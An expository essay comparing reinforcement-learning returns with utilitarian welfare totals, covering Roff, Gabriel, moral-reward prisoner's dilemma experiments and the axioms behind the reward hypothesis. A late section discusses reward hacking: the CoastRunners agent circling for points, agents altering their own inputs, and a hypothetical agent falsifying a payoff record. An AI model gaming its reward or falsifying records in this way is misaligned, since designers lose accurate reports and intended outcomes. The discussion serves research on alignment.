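# Adding reward over time and adding welfare across persons

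## The two sums

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, called reward. Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, where welfare is how well a person's life goes for them. A reinforcement-learning agent adds up the rewards it receives at different moments of its own run, while a utilitarian adds up the welfare of different people. A reward maximiser can still look like a utilitarian, because both try to make a sum as large as possible.

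### The return

In reinforcement learning, the program is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives some information about the state of the environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives information about the new state, along with a reward, which is a single number and may be negative. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each situation. Many tasks divide into episodes, which are separate runs with a start and an end, such as games of chess or trips through a maze.

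An action that earns a large reward at the next step can spoil the steps after it. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on to the end of the episode. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each further step of delay. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less, and the sum stays finite even in a task that never ends, as long as the rewards are bounded.

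Take a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its designer sets a reward of 1 for each can, −3 whenever the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot, and 0 otherwise. Let γ be 0.9 and let the episode last four steps. Suppose that a policy of searching without a break earns the rewards 1, 0, 1 and −3. The return is then

G = 1 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 1) + (0.729 × −3) = −0.377.

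Suppose another policy sends the robot back to its charger after the first can, and earns 1, 0, 0 and 1. Its return is 1 + 0.729 = 1.729, so it is the better policy, although the robot brings in two cans either way. Because chance usually affects what a policy earns, the agent's objective is the expected return, which is the average return over the ways an episode could go, weighted by their probabilities.

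Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising an expected sum of this sort. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions a goal has to meet for the hypothesis to hold. It allows several forms of the sum, including the plain total over an episode, the discounted sum above and the average reward per step. In all of these, r has a subscript for time but none for persons.

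### The utilitarian total

The utilitarian sum is

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where n is the number of people and each term is the welfare of a different one of them. If three people have welfare levels of 8, 7 and 3, then W is 18. The person who is deciding what to do appears in the sum as one term among the others. John Stuart Mill put this plainly in 1861, in a passage that Benicourt (2008), in *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism*, quotes: the standard is "not the agent's own greatest happiness, but the greatest amount of happiness altogether". (By "agent" Mill meant whoever is acting.)

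Philosophers disagree about what the w's should measure. The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick meant happiness, which they understood as pleasure and the absence of pain. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, a longtime critic of utilitarianism, holds that more modern utilitarians count the fulfilment of desires, and he traces that version back to Sidgwick. Benicourt objects that Sidgwick held no such view, and the definitions she quotes from *The Methods of Ethics* support her, since they refer to pleasure and pain but not to desire. On either reading, W has the same form and the addition makes sense only if different people's gains and losses can be measured on the same scale.

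### Five parts of utilitarianism

W is only a number, so a moral theory based on it also needs claims about what makes outcomes good and how choices depend on outcomes. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), Sen divided utilitarianism into three such claims, the first three in the list below. Impartiality and maximisation are often treated as part of those three, but it helps to state them separately.

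1. Consequentialism: the goodness of the resulting states of affairs ultimately determines every choice, whether of an action, a rule, an institution or a motive.
2. Welfarism: the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the welfare of the people in it.
3. Sum-ranking: to compare the welfare in two states of affairs, one looks only at the two totals.
4. Impartiality: equal welfare has equal weight, whoever has it, so that swapping two people's positions changes nothing.
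5. Maximisation: the right choice is the one with the best outcome available, and a merely good outcome is not enough.

A person can accept some of these and reject others. Consequentialism leaves open what makes an outcome good, so someone who judges outcomes by the knowledge or beauty in them, or by how many promises people have kept, is a consequentialist but not a welfarist. Sen's *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* criticizes the features of utilitarianism that do not come from consequentialism.

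Welfarism does not imply sum-ranking either. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) defined welfarism as the less demanding view, with utilitarianism as a special case. Another special case is maximin, which judges a state of affairs by the welfare of its worst-off person. (Many people credit this rule to the philosopher John Rawls, but Sen pointed out that Rawls applied it to social goods, not welfare.) Suppose three people have welfare levels of 8, 7 and 3 in one outcome and 5, 5 and 5 in another. Sum-ranking favours the first outcome because its total is 18 rather than 15, while maximin favours the second because its worst-off person has 5 rather than 3. Sum-ranking favours even a tiny increase in the total over any improvement in how equally welfare is distributed.

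Impartiality is harder to separate from the sum. An unweighted total over everybody is impartial, because swapping any two people's terms leaves W unchanged. But maximin is impartial too, so equal treatment need not lead to a sum. The philosopher Richard Hare claimed that giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests would lead to utilitarianism. Sen replied with the example of dividing a cake among people who each benefit less from every further slice. The total is greatest when one more crumb would do everybody the same amount of good. This division also leaves people equally well off if they are all alike, but it may not if they differ. Sen thought it far from clear that "equal weight" had to mean equal weight for the next crumb, with no attention to how well off each person was overall. That seems right, because Hare's principle rules out favouritism, and getting from there to addition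 takes a further argument.

Maximisation concerns how to choose between outcomes, not how to rank them. Sidgwick defined right conduct as that which produces "the greatest amount of happiness on the whole". Someone could rank outcomes as he did but hold that an act is right if its outcome is good enough, and so permit acts that Sidgwick considered wrong.

### Persons as rows, moments as columns

Both sums fit on one table. Suppose that the entries below measure how well each of three people fares at each of three moments.

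| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Ben | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Chidi | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Whole column | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 |

A return sums the entries in a single row. If Ana's entries were the rewards of a learning agent and γ were 1, the agent's return would be 8. A utilitarian total sums the entries in every row, which gives 18. Now suppose an action raises Ana's third entry by 2 and lowers Ben's by 3. Ana's sum rises from 8 to 10, while the total falls from 18 to 17. An agent that maximised Ana's sum would take the action, but a utilitarian would refuse it. A longer episode would not remove this disagreement, because the return would include more of Ana's entries but still none of Ben's.

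The table assumes that the welfare of a whole life is the sum of the welfare at each moment. W does not need this assumption, because it requires only a figure for each person in the last column, however one arrives at it. A utilitarian may think instead that the order of events matters, for example that a life which improves is better than one with the same moments in reverse.

The classical utilitarians mostly did add up moments, and one of them wrote out the full sum. In 1881 the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics*, defined the greatest possible happiness as the greatest possible value of

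∫∫∫ dp dn dt

in which dp is a just perceivable increment of pleasure, dn is a sentient individual (any being that can feel) and dt is an instant of time. Time runs from the present into the indefinite future. Two years before the book came out, Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus*, had given the same quantity in words: "Number of enjoyers × duration of enjoyment × degree thereof".

The three integral signs correspond to three steps on the table. Adding the increments dp that one individual feels at one instant gives the height of that individual's pleasure at that instant, which is a single entry. Integrating over dt adds the entries along a row, and integrating over dn adds the rows together. If the entries measure pleasure, the result is the 18 in the corner. Edgeworth gave every instant the same weight, so the fair comparison is with a single agent's return in which γ is 1. That return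 has a reward where he had the height of pleasure, and it has a sum over time, but it has no sum over individuals to correspond to dn.

Edgeworth made the same distinction long before there were learning machines. He imagined a hedonimeter, a perfect instrument that would plot the intensity of one person's pleasure from moment to moment as a curve. The area under the curve between two dates is that person's happiness over the period. Extended into the infinite future, the area is "the end of pure egoism", what a perfectly self-interested person would maximise. The end of pure utilitarianism adds a dimension for the number of sentient beings and integrates over all of them as well. The calculus of economics needed units of intensity and time, but the moral calculus also had to compare one person's happiness with another's. In the moral calculus, any individual who felt one unit of pleasure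 for one unit of time was to "count for one".

He also described the people in between, who he thought were the majority. They count a neighbour's happiness at a fraction of their own, and the fraction shrinks as social distance grows. If Ana gives half weight to Ben and to Chidi, her sum is 8 + 3.5 + 1.5 = 13. This is a sum across persons, and she may maximise it as strictly as any utilitarian, but it fails the test of impartiality because exchanging Ana's row with Chidi's lowers it from 13 to 10.5.

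Of the three dimensions, Edgeworth thought two were easy to measure, since a census could count individuals and a clock could count time. Intensity was harder, and he could only postulate that every just perceivable increment of pleasure was equal to every other. The designer of a reinforcement-learning task does not have to measure reward, because the designer chooses the rule that produces it. A robot learning to walk may get a reward in proportion to its forward motion, and an agent in a maze often gets −1 for every step until it escapes, which makes short routes score better than long ones. The −1 is there to produce a behaviour and is not a measure of the agent's suffering. Bowling and colleagues distinguish the case in which the agent that does the maximising also holds the preferences from the case in which a designer has a goal and a separate agent pursues it, and they note that the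 second is common in practice. In that second case, the numbers in the row stand for what the designer wants done. The size of a program's return does not settle whether the program could have any welfare of its own. Nor does a reward have to track the welfare of the people around the agent. The designer of the can-collecting robot could add a reward of −1 for every time somebody in the office shouts at it, and that −1 would be the same whether the person was mildly annoyed or seriously distressed.

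## Does maximising reward make an agent utilitarian?

Heather Roff's *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that reinforcement learning builds in "a brute form of hedonistic act utilitarianism". This theory treats pleasure as the only good and judges each act directly by how much good it produces, instead of judging the rules that people live by. If Roff is right, designers who choose reinforcement learning also choose a moral theory, whether or not they mean to. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) draws on her essay to make a weaker claim, that reinforcement learning suits theories like utilitarianism better than it suits their rivals.

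### Roff's three likenesses

Roff's case rests on three similarities between a reinforcement-learning agent and a utilitarian. Both aim at a good outside themselves, both maximise, and both decide by following a signal that is not itself moral.

The outside good comes from the way reinforcement learning separates the agent from its environment, which supplies the reward under a rule the agent does not choose. Roff compares the environment to a billiard table and the agents to the balls. A chess program learns from its environment which moves are good, but it cannot add a ninth row to the board. She finds the same structure in utilitarianism, which "is not a doctrine of egoism" and tells people to fit their conduct to a good that exists independently of them. But the reward rule is outside the agent in the sense that somebody else wrote it, while the utilitarian's good is outside the agent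 because most of it is other people's welfare. A man who cares only about his own comfort doesn't choose the facts that determine what makes him comfortable either, and that does not make him a utilitarian.

Reinforcement learning and utilitarianism are alike in that both maximise a total. Roff quotes the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which says that an agent's only objective is the greatest total reward in the long run, and she notes that utilitarians have also argued about how long the long run should be. She then borrows the philosopher Will Kymlicka's distinction between two ways of understanding the utilitarian instruction to maximise. On the egalitarian view, the basic idea is to give everybody's interests the same weight, and maximising is a by-product. On the teleological view, the greatest total is itself the goal. Roff puts reinforcement learning on the teleological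 side, which seems correct but weakens her argument somewhat. On the egalitarian view, utilitarianism begins with equal concern for persons, so an agent that has only the instruction to maximise is not utilitarian.

The least convincing similarity is in how the agent and the utilitarian decide. Roff describes a utilitarian who works out which of her options will give her the most pleasure and picks it. Pleasure and pain guide her as reward guides the agent. To show how act utilitarianism can go wrong, Roff imagines jumping a queue because her own time seems worth more and the time saved will bring her pleasure. She points out that if everybody did this, there would be no queues.

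A utilitarian would have to count the people in the queue as well. Suppose six people are waiting, and everyone takes two minutes at the counter. Somebody who moves from the back to the front saves twelve minutes and makes each of the other six wait two minutes longer, a total of twelve minutes. The total waiting time stays the same, and the annoyance of six people counts against the act. An act utilitarian could approve only if the queue-jumper's time was worth more than theirs, perhaps because of a sick child at home. A person who maximised only their own pleasure would go to the front whenever they could get away with it.

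The same thing happens in Roff's discussion of reward hacking, which is when an agent collects reward in a way its designer did not intend. She compares it to Jeremy Bentham's remark that the children's game pushpin is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. She suggests that a father who plays pushpin all day and ignores his children does wrong only by some standard other than pleasure. This is true if only his own pleasure counts. But in a utilitarian total, his children's unhappiness counts as much as his enjoyment, so no other standard is needed to condemn him.

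Roff foresees the objection that the "utility" in a utility function is not the utility of the utilitarians. She replies that the word and the idea passed from Bentham through economics and the game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern into computer science, with their content unchanged. This history explains the shared vocabulary, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility represents the preferences of one chooser, and other people affect it only if that chooser cares about them.

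Earlier in the essay, Roff comes close to conceding the point. She writes that a reinforcement-learning agent is "not a priori social", while utilitarians rely on moral education and on what John Stuart Mill called the social feelings of mankind to extend a person's concern from their own pleasure to everybody's good. She calls this a slight divergence, but it seems large, because this wider concern separates a utilitarian from somebody who just likes pleasure.

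### If reward were pleasure

Sutton and Barto suggested, in a passage that Gabriel quotes, that rewards might be analogous to pleasure and pain in a biological system. If we take the analogy literally, so that each unit of reward is a unit of pleasure for the agent, then an agent that maximises its return maximises its own pleasure over its whole run. It behaves as prudent egoists do when they go to the dentist today to avoid toothache next year, or are kind to the neighbours because kindness is in their own interest. Its goal is Edgeworth's "end of pure egoism", the area under one individual's curve of pleasure over time.

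Researchers who build such agents sometimes call them selfish. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) use the name "Selfish" for an ordinary learning agent that maximises its own score in a game. They add in a footnote that selfishness can itself count as a moral choice, which they call rational egotism. Their utilitarian agent has a different reward.

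An egoist of this kind could pass for a utilitarian because it judges actions by their results, values only welfare, and always wants more of it. It lacks only impartiality, and a test with a single agent will not reveal that.

An agent with a discount factor of 1 gives equal weight to rewards at every moment of its run, so it will give up 3 units today for 5 units next month as readily as for 5 units tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, it would refuse the exchange if the 5 units came ten steps later than the 3, because they would be worth only about 1.7. Removing the discount does not make the agent impartial between persons, since its return still has no term for anyone else's welfare.

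Roff does have a category that could include the egoist. She separates agent-neutral utilitarianism, in which each person judges as an impartial observer would, from an agent-relative kind, in which what counts as good depends on the agent's own point of view. A person might give extra weight to friends and fellow citizens, for example. If an agent-relative utilitarian may give everybody else no weight at all, then a reward maximiser whose reward is pleasure counts as a utilitarian, but so does every egoist, and we learn little about reinforcement learning by calling the maximiser utilitarian.

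### Gabriel's weaker claim

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, doubted what he called the simple thesis, which holds that engineers can first solve the technical problem of getting an AI system to follow some set of values, and then load whichever values people choose. He thought the method might favour some values over others. Reinforcement learning produces powerful optimisers, and he thought they would probably be easier to align with moral theories that have the same structure, "based on maximizing reward over time in the face of uncertainty". Consequentialist theories have that structure. His main example is act utilitarianism, and he quotes Roff's remark that it and reinforcement learning are very much alike.

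This claim leaves open what the reward contains, so it avoids most of the objections to hers. It is also less specific to utilitarianism than it may appear, since egoism and consequentialist theories that value something other than welfare also tell people to maximise a quantity over time under uncertainty. Sums of welfare do suit a return especially well, because the total is the same whether one adds over people or over moments first. But a designer can also have an agent maximise something that no moral theory values, such as chess wins. Such an agent is not a welfarist, because its reward for a win does not depend on how the opponent feels about losing.

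One of Gabriel's two main examples of theories that fit less easily is satisficing, which requires only that people have enough of certain goods. He offers quantilizers as a partial answer. This design, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, can make an agent indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes. An ordinary reward can also capture part of satisficing. If a designer gave an agent a reward of 1 for each person who has enough to eat and nothing for any surplus, the agent would have no reason to pile up food. But it would still maximise, and might go to great trouble to raise somebody's chance of having enough from 99 to 99.9 per cent. Roff proposed a more thorough change, an agent that can register that it has "had enough" reward, but admitted that the mathematics would be hard.

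His other example is rights, which are claims an individual holds against the group and which greater total welfare for other people does not override. Gabriel thought it might be difficult to guarantee that an agent would respect rights if it learns and chooses mainly by optimisation. He added that Kantian theories are even more demanding, since an agent would need to understand what a reason is before it could apply them.

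Later authors have repeated Gabriel's point, sometimes more firmly. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on getting AI systems to act on human values. They report that consequentialism and utilitarianism "have thrived under machine learning paradigms", and cite Gabriel on the role of utility functions and reinforcement learning. Most of the papers they identified as deontological (about duties and rules) were theoretical analyses, and implementations were rare. This fits Gabriel's prediction but is weak evidence for his explanation, because McKinlay and colleagues also mention utilitarianism's long history in economics, and researchers who learned their mathematics from economists might have used sums of utility whatever the training method.

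Not everyone who works on the problem shares his doubts. The survey *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) treats moral values as interchangeable parts that a system's user can put in, which is close to the simple thesis. It describes three ways of combining explicit moral principles with learning: as rewards, as constraints on what the agent may do, and as written principles for a language model.

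### Rewards for keeping rules

A reward can depend on the action itself as well as on its effects. For example, a designer can subtract 5 from the reward every time an agent breaks a promise, even if breaking it leaves everyone involved better off. An agent with this reward gives weight to keeping promises in themselves, while act utilitarianism values keeping them only for the effects. So a reward maximiser need not judge actions by their effects on anybody, which refutes the claim that reinforcement learning must be utilitarian.

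The agent still treats the rule in a somewhat consequentialist way. Suppose it can break one promise now to avoid having to break two later. With no discounting, its return is −5 if it breaks the promise and −10 if it keeps it, so it breaks the promise. Many people who believe in duties would refuse, because they think a duty not to break promises limits what they may do now and does not require them to keep the number of broken promises low. Increasing the penalty doesn't change the agent's choice, because it multiplies both returns by the same factor. A discount factor of 0 would make the agent keep the promise, because it would then consider only the present act, but it could no longer plan.

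Dargasz (2025), in the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes this difficulty in general form. Philosophers "consequentialize" a moral theory when they restate it as a ranking of outcomes, for example by counting a broken promise as a bad feature of an outcome. Dargasz argues that rewards can implement only theories that can be restated this way, and that philosophers disagree about whether all theories can be. The simplest restatement fails in the example of the two promises.

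Dargasz's own example is a robot that has to carry a package over a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand on the bridge, and some fall into the river and will drown unless the robot rescues them. A designer could set a penalty for pushing somebody off and a bonus for a rescue. Suppose one person is drowning while another blocks the way. If the bonus is 8, the penalty is 10 and the chance of pushing the second person off is one half, rushing across has an expected value of 8 − 5 = 3, so the robot rushes. If the penalty is 20, the expected value is −2, so it waits. Dargasz objects that the robot's choice depends on these numbers and nobody directly controls it. The designer may have chosen 10 or 20 without thinking about such a case.

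One alternative is to keep the rule out of the reward. Dargasz describes work by Neufeld and colleagues, who added a "normative supervisor" that removes any available action forbidden by a set of rules. The agent then maximises reward over the remaining actions. Such a rule can hold whatever the rewards are, so an agent can maximise reward and still respect a limit on its own conduct. But someone has to write the rules in advance. Gabriel noted that promising methods of optimising under constraints also need their constraints specified in advance, and tend to respect them only approximately.

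### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game, shows where impartiality would have to come from. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the table, the agent's payoff comes first and the other player's second.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the agent's reward is its own payoff. If the other player cooperates, the agent earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the agent earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Either way, it does best in each round by defecting. Two such agents end up with 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

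If the reward is instead the sum of the two players' payoffs, the agent does best by cooperating whatever the other player does. Cooperating earns 6 rather than 5 if the other player cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the other player defects. The learning algorithm, the game and the instruction to maximise are unchanged. The agent is impartial only because the designer gave the other player's payoff the same weight in the reward as the agent's own.

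Cooperation does not show that an agent is impartial. Someone who gave the other player's payoff three quarters of the weight of their own would also cooperate, since 3 + 2.25 is more than 5 if the other player cooperates, and 3.75 is more than 1.75 if the other player defects. Repeating the game can also make cooperation the better choice for a purely selfish agent. The strategy tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against tit for tat, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no final round, constant cooperation has a return of 30 and constant defection a return of 14.

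An agent that maximises the players' total payoff does not always cooperate either. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 7 instead of 5, the total would be 7 when one player defected and 6 when both cooperated. The agent would then defect against a cooperator and leave them with nothing.

### Experiments with moral rewards

Tennant and colleagues changed the reward in this way for learning agents. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation gave each agent 3, for a total of 6, and mutual defection gave each agent 2, for a total of 4. When only one agent defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 1, for a total of 5. Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds, and each agent could see only what both had done in the previous round. The researchers repeated every pairing 100 times.

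All the agents used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table estimating the return from each action in each situation. After each round, the agent moved the relevant estimate 1 per cent of the way towards the sum of the reward it had just received and 0.9 times the highest estimate for the new situation. It chose at random at first and relied more on the table as the run went on. The types of agent differed only in their reward. The last column below shows what each type had learned to do against the selfish agent in the prisoner's dilemma by the end of the runs.

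| Agent | Reward in each round | Against the selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff | Both defect |
| Utilitarian | Its own payoff plus the other player's | It cooperates and the other defects |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | It cooperates and the other defects |
| Equality | 1 minus the gap between the payoffs divided by their sum | Both defect |
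| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | It cooperates and the other defects |

The selfish agent learned to defect against every opponent. The utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents never defected, so in every run they cooperated with one another and the selfish agent exploited them. Cooperating with an opponent who will defect in any case still maximises the sum of the two payoffs. If the utilitarian agent cooperates, it gets 1 and its opponent gets 4, for a total of 5. If it defects, each gets 2, for a total of 4. An impartial agent therefore cooperates, although a prudent egoist would defect to get 2 instead of 1.

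The agents with rule-based rewards are just as important for Roff's claim. The kindness agent's reward did not depend on anyone's payoff, yet the agent behaved like the utilitarian agent and produced the same total. An observer who saw only the play could not have told which agent's reward was the sum of the payoffs.

The equality agent considered both payoffs but did not add them. Its reward was 1 whenever the two payoffs were equal, so mutual defection at 2 each was as good for it as mutual cooperation at 3 each. When it played a copy of itself, half the runs ended in mutual defection, and it exploited the cooperative agents in 15 to 20 per cent of runs. Tennant and colleagues attributed this to slow learning, and in longer experiments the agent gradually became cooperative.

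The selfish agent sometimes cooperated in two other games. In the volunteer's dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, two selfish agents cooperated with each other in 21 per cent of runs. In the stag hunt, where each player's best reply to cooperation is to cooperate, a selfish agent and one of the reliably cooperative agents reached mutual cooperation in more than 55 per cent of runs. The selfish agent's reward was still only its own payoff, but the payoffs in these games made self-interest and the common good overlap more often.

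A follow-up, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), mixed different kinds of agent in larger groups and found that some of the moral agents could steer selfish ones towards cooperation. Exploitation is therefore not the only possible outcome when moral and selfish agents interact.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, then did something similar with a language model. They fine-tuned (further trained) Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model with about two billion parameters, on the prisoner's dilemma. Each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a defector who met a cooperator received 4 and the cooperator received nothing. The prompt never named the game and called the two choices "action1" and "action2", so that the model could not simply repeat what it had read about the game.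 Training lasted 1,000 episodes, each made up of a few games followed by one update of the model. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

When the model was rewarded with its own payoff, it learned to defect against a tit-for-tat opponent. When it was rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs, it learned to cooperate, although the prompt asked which action would achieve the highest possible score. A model trained with a penalty of 3 for defecting against a player who had just cooperated almost never did so. A model trained on this penalty combined with its own payoff cooperated about half the time but still avoided defecting against a cooperator. Some models were trained on selfish payoffs for 500 episodes and then on one of the moral rewards for another 500, and they partly unlearned their selfish play.

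The selfish model did not even become a good egoist, because it had learned to do well in individual rounds in a way that reduced its total payoff. Over ten rounds against a tit-for-tat player who opens by cooperating, constant defection earns 13 (4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine), while constant cooperation earns 30. Rewarding an agent with its own payoff therefore does not guarantee that it acquires the foresight of the prudent person in the philosophical comparison.

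A designer who wants to use the sum as a reward has to know or reliably estimate the other player's payoff. Tennant and colleagues point out that their rule-based reward needs only a memory of the opponent's last move, which makes it easier to use when that information is missing. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies cooperation between agents that do not observe each other's rewards. A model can also be given a moral preference without using a reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a method that works out the best choices for a self-interested player and for a morally motivated one in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, then uses those choices as examples for the language model GPT-4o to imitate.

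### What the trained agent aims at

An agent trained to maximise a reward need not end up trying to maximise it, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. A Q-learning agent chooses actions using a table of estimates of its future reward, but a language model trained by reinforcement learning has no such table. Training makes the outputs that earned more reward more likely, but it never writes the rule for the reward into the model. The model could acquire any habit or aim that led to good scores in the situations it met during training, and it keeps that habit or aim after training ends and the rewards stop.

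Tennant and colleagues tested their language models on four games that the models had not trained on. The model trained to maximise the sum of both players' payoffs cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs were and whatever the opponent had just done. It cooperated even in a game where players had to defect to achieve the highest total, as a utilitarian would have done. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating also maximises the sum, so the training gave the model no reason to learn one rule rather than the other. The researchers suggest this explanation, and also that the model may have been unable to take its opponent's previous move into account.

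Two further tests suggest that the models had learned a habit of responding to the action names. When the researchers gave them unrelated prompts that had no payoffs but used the same two names, the models often chose in much the same pattern as before. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the names, the models' behaviour changed, because their choices had become tied to the names and they could not reason about them in reverse. These results come from one small model and one simple game, and a larger model with more varied training might well learn something closer to the sum.

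The main reply is based on that possibility. A habit such as always cooperating lasts through training only while it earns at least as much reward as the alternatives. If the training had included the game in which the best total requires defection, the habit would have earned less reward there, and further training would have removed it. As the range of situations widens, fewer habits score well in all of them, but a sufficiently capable agent that aims at the reward itself scores well everywhere. On this view, long and varied training should push a capable agent towards treating reward as its goal, or at least towards behaving as if it did.

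There is some evidence that training can lead an agent to pursue reward instead of the designer's purpose. Gabriel describes an agent that researchers trained to get a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. This does not quite prove the reply, because an agent could have learned to go round in circles without having any notion of a score. In general, training can rule out only habits that reduce reward during training, so two agents may behave identically in every training situation and differently in a new one.

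The reply would not help Roff much even if it were entirely correct. Roff cites computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's argument that reinforcement-learning agents would take a realistic opportunity to alter their own inputs just before receiving them. She compares this to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any pleasant experiences they like, and says this behaviour should not surprise an act utilitarian. But a utilitarian who plugged into the machine would be abandoning everybody whose welfare depended on her help, and their losses would count against her choice. An agent that had learned to pursue the reward signal itself would have no such reason to refuse, even if its designer had defined the reward as the sum of everybody's payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could get a reward of 6 by cooperating with a cooperative partner, or it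 could alter the payoff record to show 6 or more while both players got 1.

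## Two theorems that justify adding

Neither kind of addition is obviously right. A goal could depend on the best moment of a run instead of the total, and what matters morally could be only the welfare of the worst-off person, as in maximin. But each sum can be derived from conditions on preferences that don't involve adding. Bowling and colleagues proved the theorem for time, and the economist John Harsanyi published the one for persons earlier, in 1955. Both theorems start from the same piece of decision theory.

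### Four axioms

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is the finite sequence of observations and actions an agent has gone through. The ranking also covers lotteries, which give each of several histories some probability, because an agent can rarely be sure how its actions will turn out. One policy serves the goal better than another if, from some point onwards, the lottery it produces always ranks higher.

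In the 1940s von Neumann and Morgenstern set four conditions on a ranking of lotteries:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, then some chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided the rest of the lottery is the same.
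4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Bowling and colleagues explain independence with two bets on a coin flip. Both bets give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other gives a banana. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer the first bet, because it gives a better result on heads and the same result on tails.

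Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking meets the four conditions exactly when one can give each history a number, its utility u, so that better lotteries always have higher expected utility. One can change the unit and zero point of u, as with a temperature scale, without changing the ranking.

These utilities belong to whole histories, but they can be divided among the steps by defining the reward for each step as the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. So the four axioms already give a sum over time, if the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it. An agent would need a complete memory to work out such a reward. Bowling and colleagues wanted a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step, which required a fifth axiom.

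### Temporal indifference

A transition is one step of the run, made up of an observation and the action that follows it. The history t·h begins with the transition t and continues with the history h. Under the fifth axiom, temporal indifference, putting the same transition t before two histories multiplies the difference between their values by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t.

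Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between two lotteries, so that it does not presuppose any numbers. The simplest case is γ = 1, where the gap does not shrink. Suppose an agent will toss a fair coin to decide between a week in Rome and a week at home, and that t is a day of paperwork. In the first lottery the agent does the paperwork before its week only if the coin picks Rome, and in the second only if the coin picks home. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between the two. Both lotteries give an even chance of Rome or home and an even chance of paperwork, and they differ only in which week the paperwork would delay. If Rome has a utility of 10, home 4 and the paperwork −1, the expected utilities are (9 + 4)/2 and (3 + 10)/2, which are both 6.5.

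The sum follows in a few lines. Replace one of the two weeks with the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to 0. The axiom now makes an even chance of t·h or nothing exactly as good as an even chance of t alone or h alone. In expected utilities, this means that

½u(t·h) = ½u(t) + ½u(h)

and so u(t·h) = u(t) + u(h). The reward r(t) is simply the utility of t on its own. When γ is less than 1, the two lotteries have uneven odds, and the same steps give

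u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Applying this rule again to h, and then to what remains of h, breaks the whole history into rewards. With a constant γ, a history of three steps has a utility of r(t₁) + γr(t₂) + γ²r(t₃), which is the return. Conversely, any agent that maximises an expected return of this form has preferences that satisfy all five axioms.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already used a condition that is easier to picture, which they called memorylessness. Under this condition, if two histories have the same beginning, that beginning doesn't affect which of them is better. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the other four axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to temporal indifference if γ is also allowed to exceed 1.

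### Seeing the museum once

Many ordinary goals are not memoryless. Suppose a tourist spends each day of a holiday either at the museum or in the park. Her first museum visit is worth 10 to her and later visits are worth nothing, while every day in the park is worth 1. On a one-day holiday, the museum is better than the park by 9. But after one museum visit, a second is worse than the park by 1, because two museum days are worth 10 in total and a museum day followed by a park day is worth 11. Putting a museum visit first therefore turns a gap of 9 into a gap of −1. No γ between 0 and 1 can produce that change, so no Markov reward expresses her goal.

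The example works only if she cares about the park. If she wanted to see the museum once and cared about nothing else, a discount factor of 0 after the visit would be enough, since it would cancel the value of everything later.

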